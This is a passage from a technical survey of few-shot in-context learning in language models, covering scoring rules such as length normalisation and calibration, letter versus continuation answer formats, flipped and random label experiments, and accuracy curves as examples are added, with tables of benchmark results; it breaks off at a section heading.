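The "Question:" and "Answer:" labels alone don't determine whether examples help. The EleutherAI software that Dey and colleagues used puts both ARC questions and PIQA goals between these labels, but their models gained accuracy from examples on ARC and not on PIQA. The difference probably lies in the answers. A PIQA solution is a full instruction in ordinary prose, and a model can often judge how sensible it sounds without seeing the goal. An ARC answer such as "luster" can be judged only in relation to its question.

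Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, scored each answer option after a short neutral string and left the question out. On HellaSwag, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 still chose the right ending 31.1% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 43.5%, against 25% by chance. On StoryCloze, where the model also picks an ending, accuracy was 51% to 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers read through HellaSwag items and found wrong endings that stayed on topic but were strange in themselves, probably because a language model had written them.

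This difference may explain why examples help on StoryCloze but not on HellaSwag. A StoryCloze ending makes sense only with its story, so the model has to connect the two, and examples could make that requirement clearer. No experiment has tested this directly.

The *OLMES* comparison of scoring rules supports the same conclusion. It gave 15 base models five examples per prompt and scored the options in four ways, one of which, the neutral-string correction, removes whatever makes an option plausible by itself. Compared with length normalisation by characters, the correction lowered average accuracy by 13.3 points on HellaSwag and 13.5 on PIQA, the two largest losses among the nine benchmarks. It raised accuracy by 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.6 on OpenBookQA. ARC-Easy fits this pattern less well, since it lost 8.7 points under the correction but gains from examples.

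Faulty questions could also keep a score flat, because examples can't help with a question that has no defensible answer. But they could only reduce a gain. If a third of HellaSwag's questions were faulty and examples added 4.4 points on the rest, the overall gain would still be about 2.9 points, almost six standard errors for a benchmark that size.

### Length normalisation

If examples barely change accuracy on HellaSwag because the task is already familiar, the effect should stay small under any reasonable continuation score. Dey and colleagues' length-normalised scores for the Cerebras-GPT models allow a test. At 13 billion parameters, normalisation raised zero-shot accuracy on HellaSwag from 51.3% to 68.4%. Five examples then raised it to 69.4%, a gain of about two standard errors. Across the seven model sizes, five examples changed normalised accuracy by −0.1 to +1.0 points on HellaSwag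 and by −0.8 to +0.4 points on PIQA. Their effect on both benchmarks was also small without normalisation.

ARC-Easy behaves very differently:

| Model size | Raw totals, 0 → 5 examples | Gain | Length-normalised, 0 → 5 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 38.0 → 35.6 | −2.4 | 34.8 → 35.0 | +0.2 |
| 256M | 41.0 → 42.2 | +1.2 | 37.6 → 39.1 | +1.5 |
| 590M | 46.4 → 47.5 | +1.1 | 41.2 → 44.9 | +3.7 |
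| 1.3B | 50.8 → 52.9 | +2.1 | 45.8 → 51.2 | +5.4 |
| 2.7B | 57.1 → 59.0 | +1.9 | 52.5 → 57.6 | +5.1 |
| 6.7B | 64.3 → 66.7 | +2.4 | 57.9 → 66.8 | +8.9 |
| 13B | 71.4 → 74.3 | +2.9 | 67.3 → 74.7 | +7.4 |

Normalisation more than doubles the gain from five examples at every size from 590 million parameters upward, and the gain grows much more steeply with size. The extra gain arises because normalisation lowers zero-shot scores by 3 to 6 points. It hardly changes the scores with five examples, which differ by at most half a point at the two largest sizes. The examples seem to offset the penalty from normalisation, perhaps because five short answers in the prompt make another short answer more probable.

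Holtzman and colleagues found that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, without examples, scored 73.5% on ARC-Easy with raw totals and 67.0% with normalisation by tokens. In *OLMES*, where every prompt has five examples, the averages over 15 models were 77.0% and 76.5% respectively. The models differ, but the gap between the scoring rules again nearly disappears when the prompt contains examples.

The table also covers the 111-million-parameter model, which examples seemed to harm. Under normalisation, examples raised its accuracy by 0.2 points. Its accuracy with examples was about 35% under both scoring rules, so it lost accuracy under the other rule because its zero-shot score was higher there. The loss is therefore poor evidence that the examples confused the model.

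The scoring rule matters less on ARC-Challenge, where the gain at 13 billion parameters is 3.1 points under raw totals and 3.8 under normalisation. The OpenBookQA gain falls from 3.2 points to 1.4.

### Surface form competition

Length is only one reason why a correct option can get a low probability. Holtzman and colleagues describe another with this question: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is a reasonable answer but isn't among the options. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can score higher. The researchers call this surface form competition, a surface form being one particular wording of an idea.

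The proposed remedy is the neutral-string correction, using a neutral string that suits the task. For "The bar closed because", the string is just "because". The correction raises the score of "whirlpool bath", since that phrase is rare in any context.

OpenBookQA shows how much this can matter. With the question left out, GPT-3 picked the right option only 10% to 11% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The right answers there tend to be the less common strings, so raw totals pull the model towards wrong ones. These are the zero-shot scores on three science benchmarks:

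| Benchmark | GPT-3 size | Raw totals | Length-normalised | Neutral-string correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 2.7B | 17.2 | 27.2 | 42.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 175B | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.7B | 21.6 | 25.5 | 30.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 175B | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.7B | 50.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 175B | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

On ARC-Easy, by contrast, correcting scores for how common each answer is lowers accuracy. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the correct answers. These phrases are probable even without the question, so the correction removes a useful clue.

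To test whether competition was the cause, the researchers reversed the order of cause and effect in a set of questions. "The bar closed because it was 3 AM" became "It was 3 AM so the bar closed". The model then scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each option, so different wordings of the options no longer competed. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and the equally good "it was 3:30 AM" had one of about −20, making it about 55 times less probable. In the reversed order, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either option.

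Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main cause of the lower scores under the standard rules, but their accuracy figures only partly support this. Raw totals were more accurate on the reversed questions than on the original ones at four of the eight model sizes, equally accurate at one, and less accurate at three, including the largest.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes a limit on the effect of competition. Strings outside the list of options cannot change the model's choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the two best options. If the four options get 0.70, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, other strings hold only 0.10 and the gap is 0.60, so the top option wins however that 0.10 is shared out. If the options get 0.30, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, other strings hold 0.55, which is more than the gap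 of 0.20 and could reverse the order.

Five examples leave most of the competition problem in place on OpenBookQA, although examples could in principle reduce it by showing the style of answer that the test expects. With five examples, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia in *OLMES* scored 20.2% with raw totals and 40.4% with the neutral-string correction. The averages over all 15 models were 33.0% and 54.1%. The gains of 1 to 6 points that Pythia models show on this benchmark under raw totals are therefore small compared with the roughly 20 points by which raw totals understate the score.

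### How one example can lower accuracy

Examples can also introduce a bias of their own. In classification tasks, where every question has the same few possible labels, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found three biases in GPT-3:

- Majority label bias: the model over-predicts labels that appear often in the examples. With a single example, it frequently repeats that example's label.
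- Recency bias: labels near the end of the prompt pull harder. After three positive film reviews and one negative one, the 2.7-billion model called nearly 90% of reviews negative.
- Common token bias: the model prefers words that are frequent in its training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Changing only the order of the examples can greatly change accuracy. With a negative review followed by a positive one as examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter model classified 88.5% of reviews correctly. With the same two reviews in the opposite order, it classified 51.3% correctly, which is close to guessing. With one set of four examples, accuracy still ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on their order.

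Contextual calibration, the remedy from the same paper, measures the bias and divides it out. The tester first builds the prompt with its examples and puts "N/A" where the test review would go. An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The tester then divides every later prediction by these figures:

corrected score(label) = P(label | examples, test input) / P(label | examples, "N/A")

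Suppose the model gives a review 60% positive and 40% negative, so the uncorrected answer is positive. Dividing by the scores for "N/A" gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. The procedure needs no labelled data beyond the examples already in the prompt. Because "N/A" comes after the examples, its scores also reflect the bias those examples cause, unlike the scores for a neutral string without examples.

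The next table gives accuracy for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with zero, one and eight examples. The one-example and eight-example figures are averages over five random sets of examples.

| Task (number of labels) | Uncalibrated, 0 / 1 / 8 | Calibrated, 0 / 1 / 8 |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews, news topics (4) | 44.7 / 33.0 / 50.8 | 63.2 / 59.6 / 72.7 |
| TREC, question types (6) | 31.0 / 24.3 / 29.3 | 38.8 / 36.8 / 44.3 |
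| CB, inference (3) | 44.6 / 33.8 / 43.9 | 50.0 / 33.0 / 53.0 |
| RTE, inference (2) | 44.8 / 49.6 / 49.2 | 49.5 / 50.4 / 54.8 |
| SST-2, film reviews (2) | 57.2 / 67.3 / 54.0 | 71.4 / 79.1 / 82.0 |
| DBPedia, encyclopedia topics (14) | 36.0 / 25.9 / 72.6 | 38.7 / 61.6 / 74.8 |

Without calibration, one example lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks, by 7 to 12 points. Eight examples still left three tasks slightly below their zero-shot scores, though differences that small are within the variation between example sets. With calibration, eight examples raised accuracy on all six tasks, so the examples had evidently added useful information that the bias had hidden.

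The 175-billion-parameter model showed no such drop. One example raised its accuracy on all six tasks, including from 22.0% to 79.3% on DBPedia. So an example that helps a large model can lower a small model's accuracy, because the small model copies the example's label.

Calibration does not fully solve the problem, since the one-shot score on CB stayed low. Later methods refine the estimate of the bias. One of them, according to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts.

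These biases probably explain little on HellaSwag, PIQA or ARC under continuation scoring, because each question has its own options and the model has no fixed label to copy. *OLMES* provides a check, because it replaced three of the five examples on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and PIQA and retested five models, including Pythia 1B. The largest change in any score was 2.6 points, on OpenBookQA, where that is about one standard error. However, the examples were hand-picked for quality and variety, and scores could vary more with random ones.

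### Letters in place of continuations

Scoring answers by letter reintroduces the fixed labels. It also requires the model to match its answer to the right letter, a skill called symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) treats this as a separate step from finding the answer.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, measured symbol binding by giving models each four-option question in all 24 possible orders and recording how often a model chose its most frequent answer. A model that always says "A" scores 25%, the minimum, because each option comes first in 6 of the 24 orders. On 100 OpenBookQA questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored close to that minimum. GPT-3 did better, and Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on program code, did much better still. Examples raised the score across the models,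 so part of what models learn from examples under letter scoring is how to use the letters.

Robinson and colleagues then compared the two formats on the same questions with Codex, filling the prompt with as many examples as would fit. The continuation scores in the table use whichever of three normalisations worked best on each benchmark, which makes them slightly too high.

| Benchmark | Examples | Continuation, 0 → k | Gain | Letters, 0 → k | Gain |
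|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 35 | 83.7 → 86.1 | +2.4 | 73.7 → 84.5 | +10.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 83 | 63.2 → 71.2 | +8.0 | 72.0 → 87.0 | +15.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 58.9 → 66.6 | +7.7 | 81.7 → 86.1 | +4.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 57 | 84.2 → 87.8 | +3.6 | 93.1 → 94.7 | +1.6 |
| StoryCloze | 44 | 80.3 → 88.2 | +7.9 | 97.5 → 98.5 | +1.0 |

PIQA gives the best evidence for the continuation explanation. The same model answered the same questions in both formats, but examples raised accuracy more than four times as much with letters. With 35 examples, the letter score rose 10.8 points to 84.5%, about where the continuation score had started. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from the model adjusting to an unfamiliar format, and little from better physical knowledge. The researchers tested HellaSwag only with letters, and accuracy rose from 71.0% to 75.1% with one example and was 73.6% with 16.

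The ARC sets show the opposite pattern. Codex could already use the letters without examples, and seeing all the options together helped it so much that examples added less. The format can therefore increase or reduce the gain from examples.

Smaller models often cannot use letters at all. *OLMES* tested both formats with five examples:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, letters / continuation | PIQA, letters / continuation | HellaSwag, letters / continuation |
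|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 24.1 / 31.4 | 52.2 / 68.9 | 23.6 / 48.0 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 50.6 / 47.3 | 62.8 / 75.6 | 52.4 / 70.3 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 26.6 / 44.6 | 51.2 / 74.9 | 24.3 / 66.1 |
| OLMo 7B, first version | 27.2 / 46.4 | 57.2 / 78.5 | 25.0 / 78.1 |
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 | 66.9 / 51.2 | 65.6 / 80.3 | 50.0 / 80.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 / 57.1 | 77.3 / 81.6 | 63.8 / 81.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7 / 69.0 | 91.6 / 83.1 | 89.1 / 89.5 |

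Both Pythia models score near chance with letters on all three benchmarks, even with five solved examples in the prompt. A tester who measured few-shot gain this way on such a model would find almost none on easy or hard questions, and might wrongly conclude that the model learns nothing from examples.

A model's size does not determine whether it can answer with letters. The two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, have the same number of parameters, yet the later version scores 40 points higher with letters on ARC-Challenge and only 5 points higher with continuations. *OLMES* also tracked the later model's scores during training on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its letter scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens and then rose above its continuation scores. Alibaba's Qwen2, with only 500 million parameters, scored 48.4% on ARC-Challenge with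 letters, higher than its score with continuations. Small models from 2024 can thus use a format that much larger models from 2023 could not.

HellaSwag was among the last benchmarks where models did better with continuation scoring than with answer letters, as the explanation predicts for a task so close to ordinary text. Llama 3 70B still did slightly better with continuation scoring. Some later models, including Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, do better with letters, and Qwen2.5 72B reached 97.5% with letters.

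Scores published under the same test name can come from different formats. For Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge", Meta reports 78.6% using letters, while the Hugging Face leaderboard lists 60.2% using continuations. *OLMES* tests each model both ways and keeps the better score, as does *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo family. This rule gives each model its fairest single score but complicates comparisons of few-shot gain. If a model does better with continuations when it has no examples and better with letters when it has five, the difference between its two best scores reflects both the examples and the change of format.

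## Experiments that change the labels in the examples

When Codex answered PIQA questions by letter, most of its few-shot gain seemed to come from adjusting to the format. Scoring experiments can only suggest this, because every example shows both the format and a correct answer. To separate the two, researchers replace the answers in the examples with wrong ones. If accuracy barely falls, the gain must come from something in the examples other than the link between each question and its answer.

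In these experiments, a label is the answer attached to an example, such as "positive" for a film review. Most of the experiments use classification tasks.

### Wrong answers that cost little

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. Scores fell by an average of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 points on multiple-choice tasks.

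The ten multiple-choice sets included ARC and OpenBookQA, but not HellaSwag or PIQA. A random label in these sets is a random choice among the question's options, so an example might pair "Which biome has the most vegetation?" with "desert". On four multiple-choice sets, including ARC and OpenBookQA, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) gained 97% as much from examples that were always wrong as from correct ones. On classification, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points when every label was wrong, but it still did better than with no examples. Scores on single benchmarks are noisy, and much of that noise isn't visible in the average. The ARC test used only 299 questions, which gives one score a standard error of about 2.7 points.

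Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example questions with random sentences from news articles lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the question. Prompts that listed only questions or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse.

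Min and colleagues suggest that even multiple-choice answers tend to be of a certain kind, such as object names like "Bolts" and "Screws" in OpenBookQA, and that examples convey this whether or not their answers are correct. This fits the Cerebras-GPT scores on ARC-Easy, where five short answers in the prompt seemed to make another short answer more probable.

Random labels do little harm partly because the full set of labels still appears in the prompt. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters fell to 12% accuracy or less when every example carried the same label. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words. Models therefore take the possible answers from the examples, even when they ignore which answer belongs to which question.

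### Task recognition and task learning

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides the effect of examples into two parts. Task recognition means using the examples only to identify a task that the model already knows from training. Task learning means using the examples to learn a link between inputs and labels that the model did not already know.

A sentiment prompt shows how they separate the two. The reviews here are invented, and the wording around them is one of the templates from the paper:

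```
A warm and funny film. The sentiment is positive
I wanted my two hours back. The sentiment is negative
The script is dull and the acting is worse. The sentiment is negative
The whole cast is a delight. The sentiment is positive
The plot never comes to life. The sentiment is
```

The right answer is "negative". Under the random condition, the researchers keep this wording but choose each label at random, so the four reviews might be labeled "negative", "negative", "positive" and "positive". The labels no longer show which reviews are positive and which are negative. A model can still answer correctly if it can identify the task from the reviews and the word "sentiment".

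Under the abstract condition, numbers replace the labels and the word "sentiment" disappears:

```
A warm and funny film.
0

I wanted my two hours back.
1

The script is dull and the acting is worse.
1

The whole cast is a delight.
0

The plot never comes to life.
```

The right answer is now "1", and the model can infer this only from how the examples pair reviews with numbers. The researchers found that models associate "0" with negative text, so they randomly reassigned the numbers for every prompt.

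The table adds a flipped condition, in which every label is the opposite of the true one. It compares two imaginary models, one that can only recognise tasks and one that has no information about sentiment words and relies only on how the examples pair inputs with labels.

| Condition | Labels on the four reviews | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from the pairing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | positive, negative, negative, positive | negative | negative |
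| Random | negative, negative, positive, positive | negative | a guess |
| Abstract | 0, 1, 1, 0 | a guess | 1 |
| Flipped | negative, positive, positive, negative | negative | positive |

With true labels, both models give the same answer, so an ordinary few-shot score cannot tell recognition from learning.

Pan and colleagues compared true, random and abstract labels on 16 classification data sets covering sentiment, hate speech, topic or stance, and the relation between two sentences. They used up to 32 examples and 14 models: GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, OPT from 350 million to 66 billion, and LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion.

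Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as the models grew and as the number of examples rose. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points, and the smallest OPT model beat it by 5. With up to 150 test questions per data set, the GPT-3 average over 16 sets has a standard error of a little over 1 point, so sampling noise does not explain its lead. The lead does not measure the gain from adding examples, because it is relative to guessing and not to a prompt without examples. With eight examples, true labels gave small models no significant advantage over random ones, but the advantage grew in larger models.

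In small models, accuracy with abstract labels hardly changed with the number of examples and mostly stayed below the accuracy with random labels. In large models, it rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, GPT-3 175B and OPT 66B did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the true labels. LLaMA 65B also improved but remained less accurate than with the true labels.

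The abstract condition removes the task description along with the meaningful labels, so small models may do badly partly because they get no description. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a large model may work out that "0" stands for "positive" and then use what it already knows about sentiment, which would be an advanced kind of recognition. The experiment shows which models can use a new labelling, but not how they do it.

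### Flipped labels

Flipping the labels in the examples makes recognizing the task and learning from the examples lead to different answers. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped the labels on six two-label tasks, with 16 examples per label, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the flipped labels keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows them falls below 50%.

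When the labels in the examples were reversed, small models lost only a little accuracy and often stayed at or above 50%. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell no lower than the level of guessing. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model of undisclosed size. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer, so it mostly followed the new labels. Models in Google's PaLM family, which have 8 to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell below the level of guessing.

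The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the tasks. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. This agrees with the results for abstract labels, which came from different models and prompts.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Every prompt included an instruction naming the task and its labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on film reviews, counting only the answers that matched one of the labels. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models are instruction-tuned.

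| Model | No examples | 1 true | 1 flipped | 8 true | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.9 | 77.7 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 | 81.6 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 91.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 63.0 |

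Results from Gemma 3 1B are unusually direct evidence of task recognition. Without examples, the model did no better than guessing, even though the instruction explained the task. One wrongly labelled example raised its accuracy by 35 points, more than one correctly labelled example did. With eight wrongly labelled examples, its accuracy was still 18 points higher than with none.

Krishna Kumar concluded that models of this size cannot override the meaning of a label, because the semantic override rate was exactly zero throughout. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracies suggest that some of the models can override label meanings. The Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 37.4% with eight flipped examples, which means it gave the flipped label for 62.6% of the reviews. On this task it followed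 the flipped labels more than GPT-3 175B did on average across six tasks, with a quarter of the examples and less than a twentieth of the parameters. Resistance to flipped labels also didn't change steadily with size, since Gemma 3 4B resisted them more than both the 1-billion and the 12-billion version.

In the same experiments, examples harmed a small model whether their labels were correct or flipped. Llama 3.2 3B had to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. It scored 67.6% without examples, 33.6% with one correctly labelled example and 33.5% with one example with a flipped label. With eight correctly labelled examples, it recovered only to 42.9%. About two thirds of the pairs in this data set are paraphrases, so the model probably answered "similar" almost every time without examples and "different" almost every time with one. Since one example lowered accuracy almost equally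 with either label, the model can't have been misled by what the example taught. The example seems to have changed the model's default answer, much as examples biased GPT-3 towards certain labels in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

### Task learning in recent small models

Two recent papers found task learning in much smaller models than Pan and colleagues did. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences with arbitrary labels. They traced the process to attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads compare the class of the new sentence with the classes of the examples and copy the matching label. Others suppress the most recent label, which counteracts recency bias. Gao and Gao confirmed each step by disabling heads and swapping activations between prompts.

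*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) covers models that replace some or all of their attention with a running summary of the text. Two of them, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, gained only a little accuracy from correct labels but lost a lot when all the labels were wrong. When the researchers flipped the labels and counted the flipped answer as correct, both models learned the new labelling. So a small gain from correct labels does not prove that a small model is ignoring them, since the labels may only repeat what it already knew.

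These results are consistent with the finding that task learning improves with size within a model family, but they suggest that it doesn't begin at a fixed number of parameters. The small GPT-3 and OPT models are several years older than the models in the recent experiments, and differences in training may matter as much as size.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained their own models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. At each size they trained four versions with the same amount of computation, one on ordinary text and three with artificial copying exercises mixed in. They tested the models on 19 small tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking the first item in a list. The shuffled prompts had the same ten inputs and answers, but with the answers rearranged among the inputs. The table gives average accuracy for the models trained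 on ordinary text.

| Model size | 10 examples | 10 examples, shuffled answers | 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 5.3 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| 500M | 9.6 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| 1B | 20.0 | 17.4 | 9.8 |

Shuffling the answers made no difference to the smallest model and clearly hurt the largest. Sabry and Belz describe the 500-million-parameter model as hurt too, but its loss of 0.6 points is smaller than the usual variation of about 1 point between runs. All four versions lost accuracy at that size, though only by 0.2 to 0.7 points, compared with 2.5 to 2.8 points at 1 billion parameters. Even the largest model kept 87% of its accuracy with shuffled answers, probably because a list of capitalised words still shows that the answer should be in capitals.

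The number of examples barely changed the same models' scores on 14 standard benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge. From the smallest model to the largest, the average scores were 22.7%, 23.6% and 24.2% with three examples, and 23.0%, 23.6% and 24.3% with one. These results are weak evidence for the flat line on HellaSwag because the models could barely do the tasks, so they had little accuracy to lose when examples were removed. They scored 26.5% to 27.8% on HellaSwag and about 18% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives 25%. Sabry and Belz did not test the models without examples, so the few-shot gain can't be calculated from their results.

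### A task to recall and a task to work out

The number of examples a model needs also depends on whether it already knows the answers. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared two tasks on LLaMA 7B. In the knowledge task, the model completes a prompt such as "Japan->Tokyo, Germany->" with a capital city. In the category task, it sees a string of 1 to 10 random letters and must answer 0 if the string has fewer than six letters and 1 otherwise.

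On the knowledge task, accuracy was 0% without examples and 70% with one, and further examples added little. The model had already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but "Germany->" alone does not indicate that the answer should be a capital. On the category task, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy rose gradually and passed 80% only with more than seven examples, because no single example can show where the boundary between short and long strings lies.

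To see what the model extracts from the examples, the researchers then recorded its internal activations at the end of a prompt with examples and copied them into a run without examples. On the knowledge task, activations from three or more examples gave the same accuracy as real examples. On the category task, the copied activations left the model close to guessing. On a version with strings of only the letters a and b, accuracy was 78% with real examples and 57% to 61% with the copied activations, depending on how the researchers computed them. Copying the activations at every example's answer into a prompt with random answers raised accuracy to 66%. Apparently, one compact signal can hold what the model needs to recognise a known task, while the information about a new rule stays spread over many examples. The experiment covers only one model, which is slightly larger than the small models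 in the survey.

### From classification to HellaSwag and ARC

Any conclusion about HellaSwag from these experiments is an inference. Pan and colleagues left out multiple-choice data sets because abstract labels are hard to apply when every question has its own options. Min and colleagues tested multiple-choice data sets, but not HellaSwag or PIQA.

Examples would add nothing on HellaSwag if the task is so close to ordinary text that a base model recognises it unaided, and there are no recurring labels to learn. One could test this explanation by putting wrong endings in the examples. If it is right, they should change accuracy about as little as correct endings do, unless the model starts to imitate the wrong endings.

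The evidence for ARC is more direct. Most of the gain on multiple-choice questions remained when the examples had wrong answers, so examples probably help by showing what an answer looks like rather than by teaching science. This doesn't explain why the ARC-Challenge gain grows with model size in the Pythia and OpenELM families. Accuracy with random labels did not grow with size on classification tasks, and learning the correct pairing seems to contribute little on ARC. Larger models may have more knowledge that they can use once they understand the format, but none of these experiments tested that.

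Label experiments are also evidence against the idea that easy tasks gain less from examples. Pan and colleagues found that accuracy with abstract labels rose faster with model size and number of examples on sentiment classification than on natural language inference, which is harder. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with the labels "foo" and "bar". Even small models did better than guessing on film reviews, but on one inference task PaLM did clearly better than guessing only at 540 billion parameters.

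With true labels, which task benefits more from examples depends on the model. Eight examples raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 1B by 35 points on film reviews, the easier task, but by only 5 points on SNLI, a natural language inference set. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 2 points on film reviews and 15 on SNLI. The larger model already classified 90% of the reviews correctly without examples, so it had little room to improve on them. The smaller model had plenty of room to improve on both tasks.

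## Accuracy curves as the number of examples grows

A few-shot gain compares only two scores, so it cannot show whether accuracy was still rising at the chosen number of examples or had already peaked. A model that does best with two examples can seem to gain nothing if it is tested only with zero and eight. Several research groups have therefore plotted accuracy as they added examples. The curves have four main shapes: flat, rising to a plateau, rising and then falling, and falling from the first few examples.

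### Flat lines and plateaus

The longest curve for very small models comes from an arithmetic test. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes simple sums from a set of school word problems and changes the rules of arithmetic. Under one rule every answer changes sign, so 123 + 10 is −133. Under another the plus sign means multiplication, so 123 + 10 is 1,230. The model sees solved sums that follow a hidden rule and must apply it to a new sum. The test uses nine kinds of rule, five test sets of 405 questions each, and up to 512 examples.

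A model that ignores the examples and does ordinary arithmetic scores about 20%, because some sums have the same answer under both rules (2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4). The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.0 | 29.4 | 31.7 | 31.0 |
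| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19.7 | 33.0 | 45.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.7 | 42.3 | 51.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not learn the rule, even from 512 examples. The 3-billion model gained about 10 points from the first eight examples and then levelled off, while the 7-billion model was still improving slowly at 512. The smallest model scored below 20% largely because it often failed to give its answer in the required form. The scoring program could not read 61.5% of its answers with no examples and 20.1% with 32. At 32 examples it most often gave the ordinary arithmetic answer, so the examples helped it with the format but did not teach it the rule.

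The rules are hard to learn because the model has to give up the operators' usual meanings. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 7B scored 19.5% when familiar operators had swapped meanings, so it learned nothing about that rule. The same model scored 77.3% when the researchers replaced the operators with arbitrary letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4. Similarly, small models often resisted flipped labels in the label experiments. O'Brien and colleagues published this comparison only for models with 7 billion parameters or more, so it is unclear whether the 1.5-billion model has the same problem.

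A flat curve can therefore have opposite causes. On HellaSwag, examples probably add nothing because the model already recognises the task. In the arithmetic test, the examples contain all the information needed, but the smallest models cannot use it.

On more ordinary tasks, average accuracy usually levels off early. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, tested eight models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on eight data sets, including HellaSwag, film reviews and natural language inference. They drew 20 examples at random, shuffled them, and measured accuracy after adding each one. They did this for 20 shufflings of each of five draws, so every point on a curve is an average over 100 prompts. Accuracy improved mostly within the first eight examples and only slightly after that.

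The curves for individual orderings looked very different. Accuracy kept rising and falling up to the twentieth example, and the best number of examples could be anywhere from 1 to 20. Averaging hides these jumps. If one ordering gains ten points at the third example and another gains ten at the seventh, their average gains five points at each. Advice to use four or eight examples therefore holds for the average prompt but may be wrong for a particular one. A study that tests only one set of examples at each count can also find a peak or a dip by chance.

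### Five models on AG News

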